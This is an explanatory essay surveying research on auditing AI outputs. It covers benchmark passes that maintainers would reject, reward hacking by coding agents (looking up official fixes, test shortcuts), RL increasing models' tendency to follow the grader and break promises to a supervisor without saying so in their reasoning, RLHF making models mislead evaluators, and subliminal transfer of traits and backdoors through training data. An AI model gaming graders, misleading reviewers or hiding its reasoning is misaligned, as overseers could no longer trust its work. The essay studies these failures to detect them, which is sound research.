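METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects. The projects' own programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The model's code passed every test in 38 per cent of runs. METR's researchers then read 15 submissions, each for a different task, and judged that none was ready to merge into its project.

Only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one didn't do its main job properly. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the average time to do a task from scratch. Formatting faults were about as common in the submissions that passed as in those that failed, so knowing that a submission had passed gave almost no information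 about its formatting. Four is a very small sample, and the reviewers didn't work on either project.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is much stronger evidence. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest, which are widely used Python projects, reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes) that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. METR mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers which were which.

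The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches. Many of these rejections were probably over details, since they rated the average human patch as 90 per cent of the way to being acceptable. METR adjusted for this strictness:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of a model's patches accepted / share of human patches accepted

If the maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34 divided by 68, or 50 per cent. The 68 per cent is based on only 47 human patches, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 per cent, which would put the model's adjusted rate between 43 and 63 per cent. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty, but the gap it found is large. The adjusted rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

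Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, even though they had passed the tests. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many of the extra passes had poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests, but only one that takes about 8 minutes if it meant being accepted by the maintainers. Both figures are rough estimates.

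The models had only one try, whereas a human contributor would have revised a patch after reading the maintainer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and all five models are now old. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault in all four passing submissions in the earlier study.

### Passes that the agent didn't earn

The maintainers saw only the finished code. Finding out how an agent produced it requires reading the transcript. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing transcripts from five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if the agent didn't show the ability the task was meant to test. They count an unearned pass as reward hacking only if there is also evidence that the agent deliberately used a specific way around the task and that this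 was connected to the score.

The most common shortcut was to look up the official fix, which was still in the project's version history for some tasks. This was especially common on SWE-Bench Pro, where the models below made one attempt at each task.

| Model | Tasks | Passed | Reward hacking | Other unearned passes | Passes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 | 73 |
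| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 92 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 32 |

Fable 5 scores 74 per cent and Fable 5.1 scores 51. Excluding the unearned passes lowers Fable 5 to 19 per cent and Fable 5.1 to 46. That probably overcorrects, because Fable 5 might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't looked up the answers. The models also may not have had the same access to the internet and the version history, so Luo and colleagues don't attribute the newest models' low rates of unearned passes to better alignment.

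GPT-5.1 Codex's 29 other unearned passes are a different problem. Across all five benchmarks, the audit found 313 cases of a model passing a task without earning it, and in 117 of them there wasn't enough evidence to call it reward hacking. Often the task or its grader was at fault. In one case, the agent passed after putting all seven of its tests in a new file, although the task required adding them to an existing one. In another, the agent claimed to have verified a fact on a web page that had returned only its introduction. It may well have made the fact up, but nothing in the transcript shows that it exploited a weakness in the grader.

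The distinction affects what needs fixing, because a grader that accepts the wrong file has to be fixed even if the model is honest. A model trained on that task would learn to be careless even if it had never tried to cheat. Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out about tests from real projects. A programmer wrote them to check one particular fix, so a model that solves the problem in another way may fail.

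A score can mislead even when the agent breaks no rule. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. One task asked for an efficient sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts a list in order, and identified a published solution with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted the published solution without any search of its own and got full marks. Reusing a known answer is sensible engineering, but the score can't show whether the agent could have found it. Shao and colleagues measure the distortion as

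gap = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

The gap was between 0.45 and 1.00 on the tasks where they could make this comparison. Those tasks had a known shortcut, so the range doesn't apply to a typical task.

The most encouraging audit covers much longer tasks. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 projects, such as rewriting a large program in another language, and estimated that each would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and agent software attempted each project five times, for 1,300 runs in total. None succeeded in more than 30 per cent of its attempts.

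The team analysed each transcript and the submitted work with help from an LLM judge, which also scored how suspicious the run was, from 0 to 1. In 13.8 per cent of runs, the agent at least explored a shortcut, for example by probing how the tests worked. In 10.2 per cent, or 132 runs, it submitted work that contained one. GPT-5.5 submitted shortcuts in 26 per cent of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5 per cent. The benchmark's defences caught all 132, so none earned any reward. Before release, the team had told agents to look for ways to cheat, and had fixed 12 weaknesses that the agents found.

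Desai and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how many shortcuts the audit missed. If a shortcut left no trace in the transcript or the files, the defences and the judge would probably miss it, and the run would count as an honest pass. So the result is good evidence that the defences stop recognisable shortcuts, but weak evidence about other shortcuts.

### Correcting a judge's count

Nobody could read all of these transcripts. In SWE-Marathon, the models wrote an average of about 150,000 tokens per run, roughly the length of a novel. People can instead label a sample, have an LLM judge screen the rest, and check what it flags. Running the judge on the labelled sample shows how often it is wrong, so the team can correct the count.

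This takes two numbers from the sample. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of clean runs that it clears. If *p* is the true rate of reward hacking, then

share flagged = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

and solving for *p* gives

p = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 12 per cent of runs, catches 80 per cent of true cases and clears 95 per cent of clean ones. The estimated true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3 per cent.

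In 3,000 runs, that means 280 true cases. The judge flags 224 of them, along with 136 of the 2,720 clean runs. People who check all 360 flagged runs can clear the 136, but if they then report 224 cases, their rate of 7.5 per cent is too low, because the other 56 true cases are in runs that nobody read.

The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on how accurately the team measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If they measured specificity on 100 clean runs, a result of 95 per cent is compatible with a true value from about 89 to 98 per cent. The estimated rate of reward hacking could then be from about 1 to 13 per cent. The formula can also give a negative rate, as it does here if the judge flags only 4 per cent of runs, which is fewer than its false alarms alone should produce. When sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, the judge is hardly better than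 guessing, and tiny errors in either number change the estimate greatly.

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because people have to find true cases that the judge missed. In this example, someone who read 200 of the unflagged runs would find only about four. Sensitivity can also change without anyone noticing. If a new model's shortcuts are better hidden and the judge catches only 40 per cent of them, a flagged share of 12 per cent means a true rate of 20 per cent, but a team using the old sensitivity figure would still report 9.3 per cent. Human labels can be wrong too, especially when the output is convincing. If people and the judge miss the same shortcuts, the formula counts those runs as clean.

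Luo and colleagues' audit shows that a large count may rest on little checking. Two of them labelled 39 transcripts and agreed on 34 about whether the pass was earned. Their agreement was weak after correcting for chance (a Cohen's κ of 0.25), because nearly all their labels fell into one category. The same person was harsher in every disagreement. When the labels also separated reward hacking from other unearned passes, the two agreed on 31 transcripts, and the judge matched them on all 31.

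Those 31 were presumably the easier cases, and even if they were typical, a judge with no errors in 31 could still have a true error rate of up to about 9 per cent. Errors at that rate couldn't produce 71 cases of reward hacking in 104 passes, but they could easily produce the few per cent that the audit found for many models on the other benchmarks. Desai and colleagues don't report their judge's sensitivity, so nobody can correct their 10.2 per cent in this way.

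### Whether training teaches models to favour their grader

Each shortcut could be an isolated trick or come from a general tendency to do whatever the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't separate the two, because a model that follows its grader behaves just like one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of telling them apart using synthetic data.

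The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and in the other's these preferences are reversed. The documents describe what each party wants but not how models respond, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. If the copies then behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whether the model follows the wishes of the grader or of OpenAI's leaders.

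In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task.

| What the model had learned | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The difference grew nearly fivefold during training. The researchers also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations. The tendency to side with the grader against users or OpenAI's leaders rose over the run, while the balance between users and leaders changed much less. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have increased the grader's influence in particular.

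The method also gave sensible results on models whose habits the researchers already knew. Training gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points. The gap rose much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to reward hack less strongly, according to a summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

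This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to favour its grader, but it comes from one run of an old model without safety training. The trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others, and the researchers can't rule out that something in the documents made the grader more influential. Before the late version had learned from any documents, it also broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. The large difference therefore comes mostly from the copy that learned to expect a reward for honesty, which behaved well. A developer who saw only that copy's 9 per cent might conclude that the model was fairly honest.

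Reading the model's reasoning doesn't fully solve this problem. In a separate set of tests designed to bring out the tendency, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts, but reasoned about the grader in only 30 to 32 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent, they acted on the grader's preferences without mentioning them in their reasoning.

### Whether better tests could replace reading

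Some evidence suggests that reading a model's output is mainly a remedy for poor tests. If a benchmark's designers hide the answers, close the shortcuts and add quality checks, a pass may be all anyone needs to see. The best support for this view comes from SWE-Marathon, where none of the 132 recorded shortcuts earned a reward. Its checks also go beyond ordinary tests. In one run, an agent built a chat program that passed every test of its inner workings, but people couldn't get past the registration window. A second agent found the fault by opening the program in a browser and trying to use it.

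Designers can also build maintainers' standards into the checks. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, describes how the AI company Cognition had more than 20 maintainers turn their judgement into specific criteria for FrontierCode. On its hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 per cent. Each task took a maintainer over 40 hours to prepare, but the criteria can then grade any number of submissions, which in the long run takes much less of maintainers' time than reading them all.

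However, a designer can write a check for a fault only after somebody has noticed or imagined it, so these better tests depend on people having read a great deal first. The reviewers for SWE-Marathon read the logs of trial runs to find unclear instructions, unreliable tests and unintended shortcuts. The FrontierCode criteria came from people who had spent years reviewing code.

After a task is repaired, transcripts of new attempts need to be read too. Luo and colleagues removed an answer from one task's version history and confirmed that the recorded shortcut no longer worked. They then ran agents on the repaired task, and an audit of the transcripts showed that one of seven attempts had found another readable copy of the protected material. Repeating the old shortcut could not have revealed this. On another task, three models had all passed by looking up a robot's description online. After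 the repair, each made three new attempts without internet access, and only one of the nine succeeded, so the original passes had been poor evidence of ability.

Training against better tests is also risky, because a model can over-optimise for any test that supplies its reward, which is what ruined the Reddit summaries. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that a model may also learn to work out what the grader rewards. It could then pass a new honesty test because the test rewards honesty, and its transcripts might look fine.

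There is a strong case for using better tests in routine scoring, because they can check every run and a person's time is better spent closing a shortcut than finding it in a hundred transcripts. But a benchmark that is sound for one model may not be sound for the next. On the same 104 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Luo and colleagues found two cases of reward hacking by GPT-5.1 Codex and 71 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences in set-up may explain part of the increase, but a team that had audited only the older model would have little reason to distrust the newer one's perfect score.

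## Faults that human readers miss

Someone who reads transcripts can find shortcuts that coding tests miss, but only if the transcripts they happen to read contain one.

### How much reading is enough

Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of a model's outputs, and someone reads *n* of them at random. Each output is free of the fault with probability 1 − p, so all *n* are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n, and

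chance of seeing the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of outputs with the fault | 20 read | 100 read | 300 read | 3,000 read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

A reader can usually spot a common habit in twenty examples, but finding a rare fault takes far more reading. Suppose a retailer's model answers customer emails and mishandles every one that mentions an injury. If one email in 1,000 mentions an injury, someone who reads 300 replies has about a one in four chance of seeing the problem.

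A reader who sees a fault only once may not recognise it as a pattern. A single mention of a goblin in an answer about software looks like a joke. If a habit appears in 1 per cent of outputs, a reader of 300 outputs has about an 80 per cent chance of seeing it at least twice.

A reader who finds nothing wrong can use the same formula to put a limit on the true rate. The limit is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

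(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If *n* examples contain no faults, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. At a fault rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no faults in *n* examples is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, log(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean examples, the fault rate could still be about 1 per cent, which would mean 8,000 bad examples in the 800,000 that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1.

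Both formulas assume that the examples are independent, but machine-written examples often aren't. If the retailer's 300 replies come from only 20 prompts and the fault depends on the prompt, reading all 300 is little better than reading one reply per prompt.

They also assume that the reader picks examples at random. Suppose the retailer has 10,000 replies, 100 of them faulty, and an LLM judge flags 200 as suspicious, including 60 of the faulty ones. Someone who reads the 200 flagged replies finds 60 faults, while someone who reads 200 random ones finds about two. Reading suspicious examples is the better way to find faults and learn what they look like, but the 30 per cent rate among the flagged replies is far above the true rate of 1 per cent. As with screened coding transcripts, someone also has to sample the unflagged replies, which include the 40 faulty ones that the judge missed. A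 random sample of 300 has about a 29 per cent chance of including none of them.

### When wrong answers are convincing

This arithmetic assumes that readers recognise a fault when they see it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often they do. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI used on the Reddit summaries.

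In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students hired online, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether the model had produced an answer before or after RLHF. The team got the right answers for the reading task from readers without a time limit, and checked the programs with an average of 34 tests per problem.

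For the reading task, the team tried a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the team rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
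|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

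The evaluators worked just as hard after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after it, and spent slightly longer on programs written after it (558 seconds on average, against 540). The reading model had often contradicted itself or made up irrelevant evidence, but after RLHF its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programming model wrote more tangled code after RLHF, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which even wrong programs could pass. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the benchmark's. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent, but its mistake was easy to find because it was in one short function.

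A reader who accepts many wrong answers needs a much larger sample. If 1 per cent of answers are wrong, a perfect reader who checks 300 answers has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one wrong answer. The chance falls to 80 per cent for a reader who accepts 47 per cent of wrong answers, and to 59 per cent for one who accepts 70 per cent.

### What a failed replication changes

The study has a serious problem, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They re-ran the study's code for the reading task with the general reward and found that, during RLHF, it cut each story to 482 tokens before passing it to the model. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument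 only for sounding right.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas accuracy in the original study went from about 52 to about 50 per cent. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore explains most of the original model's failure to improve.

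Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check long articles either. That reasonably defends the reward model, but a developer would be unlikely to train a model to answer questions about text it isn't given. The original paper also doesn't mention that the stories were shortened.

So the reading results are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The programming results may be more reliable, although the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues didn't test a fix or repeat the human evaluation. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some further evidence that approval and misleading language can rise together. In its experiment, more than 80 per cent of responses received the evaluator's top rating after RLHF, but on one benchmark the model also made more unverified claims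 and more true but misleading statements.

The original study is still informative about readers, whatever caused the trained model to invent evidence. The evaluators had the full passage, yet they accepted 65 to 70 per cent of the model's wrong answers. They would probably have done better with more time, since 5,000 tokens take about 15 minutes to read. But someone checking thousands of training examples seldom has even three minutes for each.

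Another of the study's faults, like the template in the over-optimised Reddit summaries, is visible only when several answers are read together. Chandna and colleagues became suspicious because their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. A pre-RLHF model that Wen's team had released already answered B 88.5 per cent of the time. The team hadn't known this, although counting 20 answers would probably have revealed it.

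Wen and colleagues suggest that other language models could help evaluators by writing critiques or extra tests, but note that most studies of such help haven't tried it on subtle, misleading errors. A simple program could check every quotation against the passage, which would catch invented quotations but not selective ones. Developers can also slip answers with known errors into each batch and count how many their readers accept. Without that count, it is hard to know how far to trust a reader who reports no errors.

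### Traits that don't show in the text

Some faults leave no visible sign in the training data, so even a reader with plenty of time and an answer key can't find them. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, a "student" model acquires a trait of a "teacher" model by training on text the teacher wrote about something else. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts an experiment in which a teacher with a system prompt telling it to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. Students trained on those sequences chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers that had learned to be broadly misaligned also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

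Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences, which are easier for people to understand than lists of numbers. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as "The software update greatly improved system performance." A language model scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 on how well it kept the original meaning. The team discarded paraphrases that scored 0.95 or less and any that contained words related to the animal. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, and another copy on paraphrases from a teacher that had no instruction about animals.

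The first copy's preference for dolphins was 19.1 points higher than the second's. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles but 2 to 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls, and the owl result could be chance. The effect also appeared when the sentences attacked the animal. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased claims such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies", the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points.

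The team had a second judge flag suspicious paraphrases of the hostile sentences, then read the flagged ones. For dolphins, they found seven that softened or reversed the criticism, about 0.3 per cent of those the first judge had accepted. A person reading 100 accepted paraphrases at random would have had roughly a one in four chance of seeing any of these. Removing the seven probably wouldn't have stopped the effect, because sentences about software and microscopes passed on the preference just as well.

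Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have people check whether the paraphrases were faithful. Their evidence that nothing was visible comes mostly from language models, along with a comparison of word counts. Nobody in the study tried to guess a model's favourite animal from a sentence about microscopes, though it is hard to imagine a reader succeeding.

Other researchers have tested more worrying traits. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes students that acquired a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on) and a tendency to hack in an agent task, though the results depended heavily on the set-up. Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, report that about 250 number sequences made GPT-2 sycophantic. That result is weaker because they measured sycophancy with a model that compares texts for similarity, and a reply that agrees with a false statement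 can use most of the same words as one that corrects it.

### Why the base model matters

The effect is usually much stronger when teacher and student start from the same base model. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, derives a formula that helps explain why. Suppose training has changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ, and the student still has the original ones. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the teacher's own change is

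Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the student comes from a different base model, the same parameter may have a completely different function, and the argument doesn't apply. The argument also doesn't show how much of a trait the student will acquire. Strictly speaking, it covers only teachers whose parameters have changed, while Gisler and colleagues' teacher differed from the student only in its system prompt.

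Experiments in which the teacher and student have different base models have had mixed results. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Qwen students were trained on numbers from OLMo teachers that preferred cats, dogs or tigers, and none chose the teacher's animal more often than before. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran many more trials with small Pythia and OLMo models and found that the effect can cross between base models, though usually weakly. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

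| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting parameters but a different order of pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Sharing a base model mattered less when the student learned directly from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, a method similar to the one DeepSeek used for V4. With this method, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, even though the students wrote the training text themselves.

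Subliminal learning is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. When asked about its favourite animal, the trained model mentioned wolves 98 per cent of the time with the same prompt, but only about 1 per cent of the time with Qwen's usual prompt. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters instead of a small add-on (LoRA), so they called it an artefact. That conclusion looks too strong, because Tang and colleagues later found the effect in a small Pythia model with all its parameters trained. The fragility makes accidental transfer less likely to matter in practice, but a test with the wrong prompt can miss a strong trait.

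### Tracking sources and testing the teacher

Because the text may look clean, Gisler and colleagues suggest recording where training data came from and testing the model that wrote it. A useful record would include each teacher model's base model and system prompt. Transfer is most likely when the teacher and student share a base model, and both R1 and the model that wrote most of its fine-tuning data started from V3-Base. That is a reason to test R1 for the earlier model's traits, though it isn't evidence that R1 has any. The risk should be lower for the smaller models that DeepSeek built on Qwen and Llama.

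Testing the teacher can reveal biases that people miss when reading its data. A few questions about favourite animals would have revealed the teacher's preference for dolphins, provided the tester used the same system prompt. But testers have to think of the right questions, and a teacher's answers don't fully predict what it will pass on. When Tang and colleagues moved statements of a preference from the end of the teacher's training documents to the start, the teacher stayed about as biased but passed on much less of the bias. They conclude that developers need to examine the teacher's training data as well as its behaviour.

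A student model can learn a preference for a word even when that word is removed from the training signal. Madl removed the names of commercial entities, and the student's probability for the missing name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting level. The teacher had also raised the probabilities of related words, and those were enough to teach the preference. A scan for words that had become unusually likely could detect such a preference after training. Sycophancy was harder to detect, and four different audits missed it. About 63 per cent of the teacher's effect reached the student even after Madl removed the words that marked agreement and correction.

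All these checks work best when the developer already suspects a particular trait. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a way to find an unknown one. They had one teacher write data for ten different tasks, such as continuing number sequences, writing code and summarising news, and trained a separate copy of the base model on each. Training on code and training on news should teach different skills, but a hidden trait should change every copy in much the same way. In simplified form, they score each direction of change by

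score = average change / variance of the change between datasets

Suppose a skill has an average change of 10 and a variance of 25, while a trait has an average change of 2 and a variance of 0.1. The skill scores 0.4 and the trait scores 20, even though the trait changes the parameters much less.

For each task, the team found the high-scoring direction from the other nine copies and removed it from the tenth. This eliminated the animal preference without harming performance on the tasks where they measured it. When they instead pushed a model far along the same direction, it began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a person could see what the trait was.

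Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences, in one model with 7 billion parameters. The method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find. A harmless habit that appears in all of the teacher's data could score just as highly, so someone still has to read the exaggerated output and decide whether the change is a problem.

### A visible pattern with no measurable effect

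Readers can also find a real pattern in training data that turns out not to matter. In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, Xin (2026) audited GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for reinforcement learning. To make each question, its developers hid part of a real document and had a language model write plausible but wrong replacements. Only the right option comes from the original document, so a model trained on these questions might learn to pick whichever option sounds human.

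Xin first trained a classifier to tell original options from machine-written ones using five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly about 56 per cent of the time, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. For code questions the figure was 42 per cent.

Xin then read ten of the code questions. In every one, the wrong options were copies of the right one with a single small change, such as < in place of >. In the other subjects, the model had written new text for the wrong options, and this difference was undocumented. Ten examples were enough to find the pattern because it was so common. By the exact version of the rule of three, if all ten examples show a pattern, it probably applies to at least 74 per cent of the code questions. Xin had planned to compare the data with a paraphrased version next, but paraphrasing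 could have repaired the deliberate bug in a wrong option and left a question with two right answers, so for code Xin changed only things like variable names and formatting.

Near-identical options don't fully explain the classifier's result, since they should bring its score to 50 per cent rather than below it. The score may be lower because options from the same question ended up in both the training data and the test data. A right option in the test data would then closely resemble wrong ones in the training data.

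Xin tested whether the difference between human and machine text affected learning by training one small model on the original questions and another on a version in which every option had been rewritten in the same way. Both models then took a test with rewritten options, and a second version in which one wrong option kept its original wording. If the first model had learned to rely on the wording, its accuracy should have fallen more than the other model's on the second version. It fell by 2.1 percentage points, and the other model's fell by 2.7.

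This is only weak evidence that the pattern is harmless. Each model was trained once, for 60 steps, and scored between 19 and 30 per cent across versions of the test, when guessing would score 25. Models that have hardly learned the task can't show much about shortcuts. The wrong option with its original wording was also machine-written, so it isn't clear why a model that preferred human text would choose it.

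The comparison is still a good idea. Before paying anyone to edit 700,000 questions, a developer who finds a suspicious pattern can train two small models, one on data with the pattern and one on data without it. The models need enough training to learn the task, and the test needs to include wrong options that a model using the shortcut would be likely to choose. If the pattern is cheap to remove, it may be simpler to remove it and skip the experiment.
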